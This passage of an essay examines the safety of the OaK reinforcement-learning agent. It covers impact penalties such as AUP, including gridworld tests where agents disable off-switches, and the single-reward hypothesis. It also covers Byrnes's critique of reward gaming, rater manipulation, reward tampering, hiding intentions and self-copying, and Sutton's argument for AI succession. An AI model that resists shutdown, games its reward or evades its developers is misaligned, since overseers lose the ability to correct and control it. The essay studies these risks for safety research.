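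Owners could stop the robot from creating subtasks between inspections. It could still improve its existing options and models, but it could not form new abstractions until the next inspection. This pause would break the Alberta Plan's rule of treating every moment alike. Freezing the whole agent would be a much greater loss, since learning during operation is the main reason for building it.

### Could people approve the features?

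A more selective check would require people to approve a feature before the agent could base a subtask on it. The agent could still use unapproved features to make predictions and estimate value. People would see only the top-ranked features, a tiny fraction of those the agent tries.

With ten subtasks and one replacement a week, this would take a few minutes. With 1,000 subtasks that each lasted a month, one robot would submit about 33 features a day, and a fleet of 1,000 robots would submit 33,000. The work would grow with the agent's abilities. It would also conflict with Javed's argument in the Sequoia Capital interview that systems could do everything if designers removed people from the process and let the systems learn from experience.

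Reviewers would also have to understand what they were approving. A feature might be the output of one unit in a neural network and have no name. Javed described something similar in elite athletes, who have odd terms for very specific things they do, and sometimes no term at all. Reviewers could watch recordings of moments when the feature was high and guess what those moments had in common, but they could easily miss the cases that mattered.

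Even a feature that everybody understands can lead to a harmful option. For example, the robot might achieve "the parcel has reached the ninth floor" by wedging the fire door. Reviewers would need to see how the robot behaves as well as what it aims for, and its behaviour may change after they approve it.

### Capping the bonus

Designers could limit what the agent will sacrifice for a feature by capping the whole stopping bonus, (Wᵢ − wᵢ)xᵢ(s). If they capped only the bonus weight Wᵢ, the stopping bonus could still become large when the feature xᵢ takes values well above 1, as a count of cups would, or when the current weight wᵢ has become very negative, as it did for the patio door.

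Suppose the owners set the cap at 0.25, which is a twentieth of the penalty for a breakage. In the subtask for the kitchen door, an open door is then worth 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, and the robot accepts a breakage risk of up to 9% instead of 14%. An open patio door is worth −3 + 0.25 = −2.75, so the robot learns to leave it shut.

The cap would be easy to add, because the designers already have to decide the size of each penalty. But it would leave the robot less prepared for unusual days. After a party, for example, an open door is worth 0.7, so an option trained with a value of 0.45 may be too cautious. If the cap were zero, every subtask would turn back into the main task. A cap also wouldn't prevent harms that carry no penalty.

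### Penalising changes in what the agent could achieve

A third approach tries to cover harms that nobody listed. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The agent has its ordinary reward R and a set of auxiliary goals. For each goal i, it learns Qᵢ(s,a), the most it could achieve towards that goal after taking action a in state s. It compares this with what it could achieve after doing nothing, written ∅, and adds up the differences:

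PENALTY(s,a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,∅)|

The agent then maximises an adjusted reward:

R(s,a) − λ × PENALTY(s,a) / SCALE(s)

where SCALE(s) is usually the sum of Qᵢ(s,∅) over all the goals, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

Suppose the household robot has three auxiliary goals: keeping its battery charged, stacking plates and tidying books. If it stands still, their values are 4, 3 and 3, which add up to 10. If it squeezes past the plate rack and smashes the plates, the values become 4, 0 and 3. The penalty is 3, and with λ at 0.67 the robot loses 0.67 × 3/10, or about 0.2, although nobody told it that plates matter. If it takes over a neighbour's charger and the battery value rises from 4 to 8, it loses about 0.27, because the penalty applies to gaining abilities as well as losing them.

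The penalty covers gains as well as losses to discourage an agent from avoiding shutdown. If the agent expects somebody to switch it off, hiding or disabling the switch greatly increases what it can achieve compared with doing nothing, and a penalty on losses alone would not apply to that increase.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on five small gridworlds. The agent received reward for reaching a goal, or for rescuing a vase in the fourth test, and side effects did not reduce its reward.

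| Side effect to avoid | Ordinary learner | AUP without a model | AUP with planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner for good | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person who is pacing | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling the off-switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, then putting it back | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

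The vase and the pallet were included to reveal bad incentives that a penalty can create. One version of the penalty compared the present with what would have happened if the agent had never acted. Under this version, the agent rescued the vase, collected the reward and then put the vase back on the belt to break, because an intact vase still counted as a side effect. Comparing each action with doing nothing at that same moment removed this incentive.

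The version without a model failed the off-switch test because the agent isn't yet shut down after one step of doing nothing. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, for 1 point a step, and the discount rate is 0.996. Disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, and waiting one step is worth 249, because the agent can still disable the switch on the next step. The penalty is therefore 1, even though staying on is worth 250 points more than shutting down. The planning version compared the results of several steps of inaction, so its penalty reflected the shutdown. However, it had a perfect model of its world, which an OaK agent would not have.

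The auxiliary goals in these tests were random numbers attached to states, with no connection to crates or people. Five such goals were enough in the crate test. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent's ability to achieve one goal tends to rise and fall with its ability to achieve others.

### Larger worlds

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested AUP in SafeLife, a game based on Conway's Game of Life in which small changes can spread unpredictably. The agent earned reward for building or removing certain patterns of cells, and side effects were measured as damage to green patterns that didn't affect its reward. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, which a neural network derived from random exploration. The researchers compared AUP with PPO, the same learning method without AUP's penalty.

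| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns in a static world | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns with more green cells around | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | Similar |

A simpler penalty, on any difference from the starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in two of the three static tasks. But in the task with random new cells, it usually left the agent wandering without earning anything. AUP was therefore more dependable in a changing world, the kind OaK is meant for, but it still allowed a lot of damage.

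Increasing the penalty's strength, λ, made the agent more cautious until it eventually stopped moving. In the 2019 gridworlds, any λ above 1 kept the agent from finishing its task.

### Would AUP fit OaK?

An OaK agent would already have much of what AUP needs, because it learns a value function for every subtask and could use its models to look several steps ahead. Turner and colleagues imagined a similar case, in which a factory robot learns to handle vases, then to clean, then to make widgets. In a more ambitious job, the robot could use those earlier value functions as its auxiliary goals, and it would be penalized for breaking vases, making a mess or interfering with the equipment.

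If the designers put the penalty into the reward, every reward-respecting subtask would include it automatically. The penalty would then apply while the robot was practising, when the planner's check does not apply.

However, the subtasks' value functions could not serve as auxiliary goals unchanged. Each includes the main-task reward, so a step towards loading a cup could raise all ten values at once, and the penalty would count ordinary progress as a side effect. The agent would need a second set of general value functions that measured only how well it could attain each feature, and these would take more memory and computation.

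Curation causes a more serious problem. If the robot dropped its subtask for stacking plates, it would also drop the auxiliary goal that led to a penalty for smashing them. If the agent judged usefulness by reward after the penalty, it could even count dropping a goal that often led to penalties as an improvement. In SafeLife, Turner and colleagues kept the auxiliary goals from changing by training the auxiliary network first and then freezing it. An OaK designer could likewise set aside a group of goals that curation can't remove, but that part of the agent would no longer learn. Turner and colleagues also warn that an AUP agent can still make serious mistakes during training, which never ends for an OaK agent.

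AUP also requires a safe way of doing nothing. Standing still is harmless in a grid, but somebody would have to write a more careful definition for a robot that is halfway down the stairs with a tray. Because the penalty covers gains, it would also discourage some of the growth that OaK is meant to produce. For example, AUP would penalise the delivery robot for unlocking a store room, because doing so gives it many new things to practise.

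### Whose abilities does the penalty protect?

The auxiliary goals measure what the agent itself can do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) identifies this as a limit of AUP, which protects only the agent's own options. If the household robot locks somebody in the bathroom, it may lose no ability that it measures. *Be Considerate* (2021) describes an alternative that uses the value functions of other agents, who may have different abilities. The robot would then be penalized for locking the door because the person inside could no longer reach the kitchen. It would first have to know which objects were people and what they could do, but OaK's outline gives people no special treatment.

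Other researchers have changed the form of the penalty. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only decreases in several value functions. That would suit OaK's aim of growing abilities, but in the 2019 gridworlds the version of AUP that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the value functions with scores from any set of overseers and adjusts the strength of the penalty during operation to keep violations near a chosen rate. To use this method, an OaK agent would need a reliable report of its violations for as long as it ran.

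Nayebi adapts AUP to agents that can't observe the whole state, which would include OaK agents. The agent compares what it expects to be achievable before and after it acts. Low impact is one of five separate objectives, ranked below deferring to people, keeping the off-switch working and telling the truth, but above the task, which comes last.

Nayebi keeps the objectives separate because another proof shows that no single reward can make an agent meet all five standard criteria for accepting correction across every world of a certain kind. These worlds have an off-switch, a way for the agent to tamper with its reward, and catastrophes that the reward mistakenly counts as good. Because the proof assumes that the reward is wrong about catastrophes, it doesn't rule out success with a better one. Adopting Nayebi's remedy would mean replacing OaK's single reward with a ranked set and giving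 up the hypothesis that one number can express any goal.

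## Can the choice of reward keep such an agent safe?

Every reward-respecting subtask includes the main-task reward, so a well-chosen reward would restrain all of them, and a mistake in it would affect them all. The architecture doesn't specify what that reward should be. When Patel asked what reward a general agent should have, Sutton replied that the reward function "is arbitrary". He gave examples: a chess player's reward is winning, a squirrel's may have to do with nuts, and an animal's is generally to gain pleasure and avoid pain.

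Sutton added that part of the reward should come from understanding the environment better. This could have side effects. A household robot rewarded this way would have a reason to look in cupboards that the family prefers to keep shut, and to stay switched on, since it learns nothing while it is off.

### Can one number express what people want?

Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single numerical signal. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out when this is true. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between histories, which are sequences of observations and actions, and between gambles over histories. For the family that owns the household robot, their five conditions are

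- completeness: the family can compare any two gambles, even if only to call them equally good
- transitivity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C
- independence: if it prefers A to B, it still does when a coin toss might replace either one with the same third outcome
- continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B
- temporal γ-indifference: putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by that step's discount.

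Suppose loading a cup now is 6 points better than breaking a glass now. If the robot must take one more step first and the discount is 0.99, the difference is 5.94, whatever happens in that step.

The first four conditions are the standard axioms of expected utility, and they guarantee that some numerical score matches the family's preferences. But the reward for a step might then depend on everything that had happened before it, which no agent with a limited memory could track. The fifth condition lets the reward depend on the latest step alone:

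u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

where t is a step, h is the history after it, u is the score, r is the reward and γ is the discount. Bowling and colleagues proved that such a reward exists if and only if the preferences meet all five conditions.

Goals with a limit can fail them. For example, the family might want the robot to load as many cups as possible while breaking no more than 0.1 glasses a day on average.

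| Routine | Cups per day | Average breakages | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 0 | Yes |
| Fast | 10 | 0.2 | No |
| Coin toss: rest or careful | 2.5 | 0 | Yes |
| Coin toss: rest or fast | 5 | 0.1 | Yes |

The family prefers the careful routine to the fast one. But if a coin toss makes the robot rest on half its days, both routines stay within the limit and the family prefers the fast one. This reversal violates independence. If each cup earns one point, the careful routine scores higher than the fast one only when the penalty for a breakage is above 25. The coin toss halves both totals, which leaves that threshold unchanged, so no fixed penalty reproduces both choices.

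An absolute ranking fails in a different way, by violating continuity. If the family holds that no number of cups could justify any risk to a person, then no risk is small enough to balance a cup exactly. Ranked objectives such as Nayebi's have this form. A designer could approximate the ranking with a penalty of 10,000 points for an injury, but the robot would then accept any risk of injury below one in 10,000 for the sake of one cup.

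Completeness, which requires that any two outcomes can be compared, may be the hardest condition for real families to meet. They may be unable to say how many broken glasses are as bad as one frightened toddler. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that a reward function can only encode goals without this kind of incomparability. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) also disputes that a single number is the best general way to represent goals, and defends methods that keep several objectives separate.

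Sutton answers that people make such trade-offs all the time. In an interview for AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021), he said that someone who wants money, a car and good relationships seems to have several goals, but these are strategies for getting one reward. People have to choose between them, he said, and are good at it. He said it took him many years to become comfortable with the hypothesis, and that he would keep the single number as his "null hypothesis" for as long as he could.

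This is a reasonable way to run a research programme, but it doesn't show that people's choices meet the five conditions. Even if they do, the family still has to find the right reward. When a designer sets the goal for a separate agent, the theorem applies to preferences over what the designer observes, so if nobody can tell that the robot has shut the cat in a cupboard, the reward can't depend on it.

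### Could people correct the reward over time?

Designers don't have to get the reward right at the start if they can change it later. Sutton and his former student David Silver, who worked on the Go program AlphaGo, propose a way to do this in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), an essay about agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They first criticise how developers train language models. An expert usually rates a model's answer before anybody has acted on it, so the model can't discover a strategy that the expert underrates.

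"Welcome to the Era of Experience" argues for grounded rewards, which measure what happens in the world. A cooking assistant could learn from whether people enjoyed the cake, and a fitness assistant from heart rate, sleep and steps taken. Human reports count as grounded if they describe consequences, such as how tired somebody feels after exercise.

One such signal is too narrow for an assistant with many purposes. Silver and Sutton therefore suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and combines signals into one number according to the user's goal. The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the system adjusts the combination to raise satisfaction. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation, because the agent maximises the current reward while a higher level changes the reward to suit the user.

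The household robot's reward could start as

cups loaded − 5 × breakages − n × minutes of noise during naps

with n at zero. If the family gives low ratings on days when the robot wakes the baby, the higher level raises n, and the robot learns to work quietly at nap time. Nobody had to foresee the problem, and a few ratings change how the robot learns from thousands of steps.

Silver and Sutton see this as a safety benefit. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips uses up the world's resources. They argue that signs of human concern could change the reward before that happened. An agent could also notice when its behaviour upset people and adapt. Real-world trials take time, which may slow an AI's self-improvement. They say there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment", and they list new risks. Agents that pursue long-term goals on their own give people fewer chances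 to intervene, and agents that don't think in human terms may be harder to interpret.

OaK would make some corrections to the reward easier. If the family adds a penalty for noise, the robot's models still predict which options lead to the kitchen. Once the robot has relearned the reward parts of those models, its planner can compare the options again without waiting for every option to improve.

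The bonus weights would cause trouble, though, because they preserve outdated values, as with the patio door. If the family decided to wash up by hand and stopped rewarding the robot for cups in the dishwasher, the robot would keep a subtask based on the withdrawn reward. Designers could erase the record of past weights whenever the reward changed. But under bi-level optimisation the reward might change every day, and the record would then never be long enough to prepare the robot for rare events such as parties.

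### Why might correction fail?

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of this kind of agent, argues that the proposal would not make a powerful agent safe. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he agrees with Silver and Sutton that future AI will rely on reinforcement learning. He uses "technical alignment problem" to mean the question of what code to write so that an agent tries to do what its designers intend.

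He begins with specification gaming, in which an agent earns reward in a way nobody wanted. An agent rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. One given five years to improve a user's Spanish exam results could gather money and computing power in case they help, or bribe the examiner. Adding human feedback to the reward gives the agent another thing to manipulate. It could earn more by pressuring people into giving good ratings, or by changing them so they show fewer signs of distress.

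A second problem, goal misgeneralisation, could arise even if the reward were right. When an agent plans, it judges the results by its learned value function, which may be wrong about situations it has never met. Byrnes compares this with people who never try an addictive drug because they expect to regret it, even though it would be rewarding. Some people with an addiction take medicine that blocks the drug's effect, which amounts to editing their own reward. To the reward's designer, an agent that does this is out of control.

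This applies to OaK, whose planner also relies on learned values. Suppose the household robot has learned that a room full of cups is valuable, and it plans a route into the neighbour's house. The plan gets a high total because the robot has never been penalised there. If the robot goes, it receives a penalty and continual learning corrects the weight. This is an advantage over an agent with frozen values, but it works only for mistakes that somebody can detect and undo. If the robot instead tampered with the source of the reward, no penalty would follow.

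Developers already deal with misbehaviour by switching an agent off, changing the reward and trying again. Byrnes expects this to keep working for some time, and to produce impressive and profitable agents. He thinks it will fail once an agent can plan well enough to treat the developers' intervention as an obstacle. The agent might then hide its intentions, or copy itself to a computer the developers don't control. They would have less warning of this if the method had worked well until then.

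Byrnes also rejects the idea that an agent would become kind by living among people. Seeing a man queue for ice cream teaches you that queuing leads to ice cream, but doesn't make you want to queue unless you already want ice cream. An agent could likewise learn exactly what distresses people without caring about it. Most humans do care, which Byrnes attributes to something in the brain's own reward function that nobody yet understands. A language model gets much of its behaviour from imitating human text, so he takes its apparent niceness as some evidence that it is nice. An agent that learned from reward alone would provide no such evidence. His follow-up, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), therefore likens aligning "actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning" more to aligning the game-playing system MuZero than to aligning language models. OaK has an actor, a critic and a model, so it would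 also be a form of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning.

He replies that bi-level optimisation only chooses among the available rewards. He describes "a 100-dimensional snake pit", in which the system can set the weights on 100 signals but every setting would lead a powerful agent to do something terrible. A clever way of adjusting the weights wouldn't help in that case.

Byrnes considers several ways to keep such an agent safe. People could try to stop it from acting on bad motives, but they would be up against an increasingly capable opponent. They could reward only short-term results, which might remove the agent's incentive to seize power but would also remove the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want. Byrnes agrees with them that truly general AI probably needs long-term goals. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, but says nobody has a plan for one that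 there is strong reason to trust.

The examples of gaming are persuasive because each follows from a reward that Silver and Sutton suggested. The claim that every possible combination of signals is dangerous goes much further. Byrnes supports it with those examples and an offer to find the flaw in any reward function that somebody writes down, but these don't prove it. His argument also concerns agents far more capable than anything built from OaK's parts. Wayfarer's good behaviour in Atari games isn't evidence against his argument, because Wayfarer can't plan around its developers.

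One reader objected in the comments that gaming the reward would limit an agent's abilities as well as its safety. If agents kept producing research that only looked good, developers would have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful. Byrnes replied that a person could simply be given a reward button and press it only after checking that the work succeeded, for example when the money has reached their bank account. This could produce a very capable agent, provided it could learn from rare rewards, but the setup would stop being safe once the agent was able to take the button. It remains unclear from the exchange whether developers could check subtler work, such as safety research, well enough to know when to press.

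In a DeepMind podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver described a system that would stop making paperclips when it noticed people's distress. But he conceded that making it safe would take an enormous amount of research, and said he didn't "want to claim that we have the answers". Sutton replied to Byrnes on X in April 2025, and the two continued the argument there.

### Sutton's case for letting AI take over

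Much of what Sutton says about the future of AI would stand or fall regardless of whether OaK works. In the 2025 interview, he gave Patel a four-part argument that "succession" to digital intelligence, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions.
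3. They won't stop at human level, and will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

If this forecast is right, power will move to more intelligent beings, but we still won't know what they will want. Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly. Someone who accepts all four steps could therefore care more about the choice of reward, since these agents would inherit power. The fourth step is the least certain. Intelligence often helps people gain power, but institutions and laws also affect who gets it, and Sutton offered no evidence that this would change.

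Sutton's reasons for welcoming succession are about values. He sees it as a transition from a universe of replicators, which copy themselves without understanding how they work, to one of designed beings that can design others. He considers it the fourth great stage, after the formation of stars, planets and life, and thinks people should be proud of bringing it about. He thinks they can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring or as strangers. According to Amii's *Richard Sutton’s AI Week Keynote* (2022), he wants researchers to understand intelligence well enough to create "(or become) beings of greater intelligence". Sutton and colleagues are more mildly optimistic in the Alberta Plan. They acknowledge that people can abuse any powerful technology but say they are convinced that more far-sighted intelligence will be good for the world overall.

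Patel objected that kinship is not enough, because the Nazis were human too and nobody would be comfortable handing the future to them. Sutton replied that most people already have little influence over nuclear weapons or governments, and that he is more open to change because he considers the present state of the world "pretty bad". He agreed that people should try to make the future good, but warned them against feeling entitled because they were here first. He thought it better to work towards local goals than to insist on how the whole future should go.

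Patel then suggested that we could give AIs good values, much as parents teach children to be honest without planning their careers. Sutton asked whether there are any values everyone could agree on. Patel didn't think so, but said that this doesn't stop parents from teaching honesty. Sutton accepted that people try to teach their children general principles, and proposed one of his own, that change should be voluntary, not imposed. This concession matters because it gives people a ground for refusing some forms of succession. To apply the principle in OaK, however, somebody would have to turn "voluntary" into a reward, and an agent could satisfy a crude version by manipulating people until they agreed.

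### Who should control the reward?

In his public talks, Sutton has argued mostly against central control. The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* reports that he cited pauses in AI development, safety requirements and limits on computing power as examples of such control, and likened them to speech restrictions and tariffs. NUS News quotes him saying that "so many calls for safety are really calls for centralised control", which he thinks would undermine cooperation. His abstract for *The future of AI*, a talk at a mathematics institute, recommends "decentralized cooperation" instead, for AI as well as for people. He repeated the idea in Shanghai in September 2025, where he called it more robust than a common purpose and said that fear of AI was exaggerated, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025).

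For OaK agents, decentralisation would presumably mean that many builders and owners each choose their own agents' rewards. This has a safety advantage, because no single authority could give every agent the same bad reward. But it would leave nobody to stop the delivery robot's owner from omitting fire safety from its reward. Sutton's approach relies on agents with different goals cooperating because it benefits them. Byrnes answers that cooperation lasts only while it benefits both sides. Europeans who reached the Americas could have traded peacefully with the people there, but often gained more by killing or enslaving them. Working adults could likewise take everything their frail parents own, but most don't, because they care about their parents. Byrnes concludes that people will need AIs that care about them.

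Byrnes also thinks Sutton offers a false choice between building superintelligence as fast as possible and banning it forever under a global dictatorship, when researchers could instead work on the reward problem before they build such an agent. He doesn't accuse Sutton of wanting human extinction, and Sutton denies wanting it, but he believes Sutton is seriously mistaken about the risk. Both would prefer a future that goes well for people, so they disagree less about values than about whether an agent's motives need a technical solution first.

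Sutton told Patel that an AI might send out copies of itself to learn about different subjects and then merge their knowledge into its own mind. That knowledge could contain viruses or "hidden goals" that would change or destroy the original, and he expects this to become a major security problem. The danger matters for OaK because he and Javed want to copy experienced agents and let the copies keep learning. A copy could return with the same reward as the original, but with a value function and options that direct it toward a different goal.

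Oak Lab has said little publicly about safety. When Sequoia Capital asked Sutton in 2026 whether success would make humans irrelevant, he said he didn't think so "at all" and predicted that the world would become more exciting for them. Neither he nor Javed discussed in that interview who would choose an agent's reward. Few critics have addressed the safety of OaK by name. The researchers who discussed OaK on TalkRL mainly considered whether it would work, and Byrnes was writing about the broader programme it belongs to.
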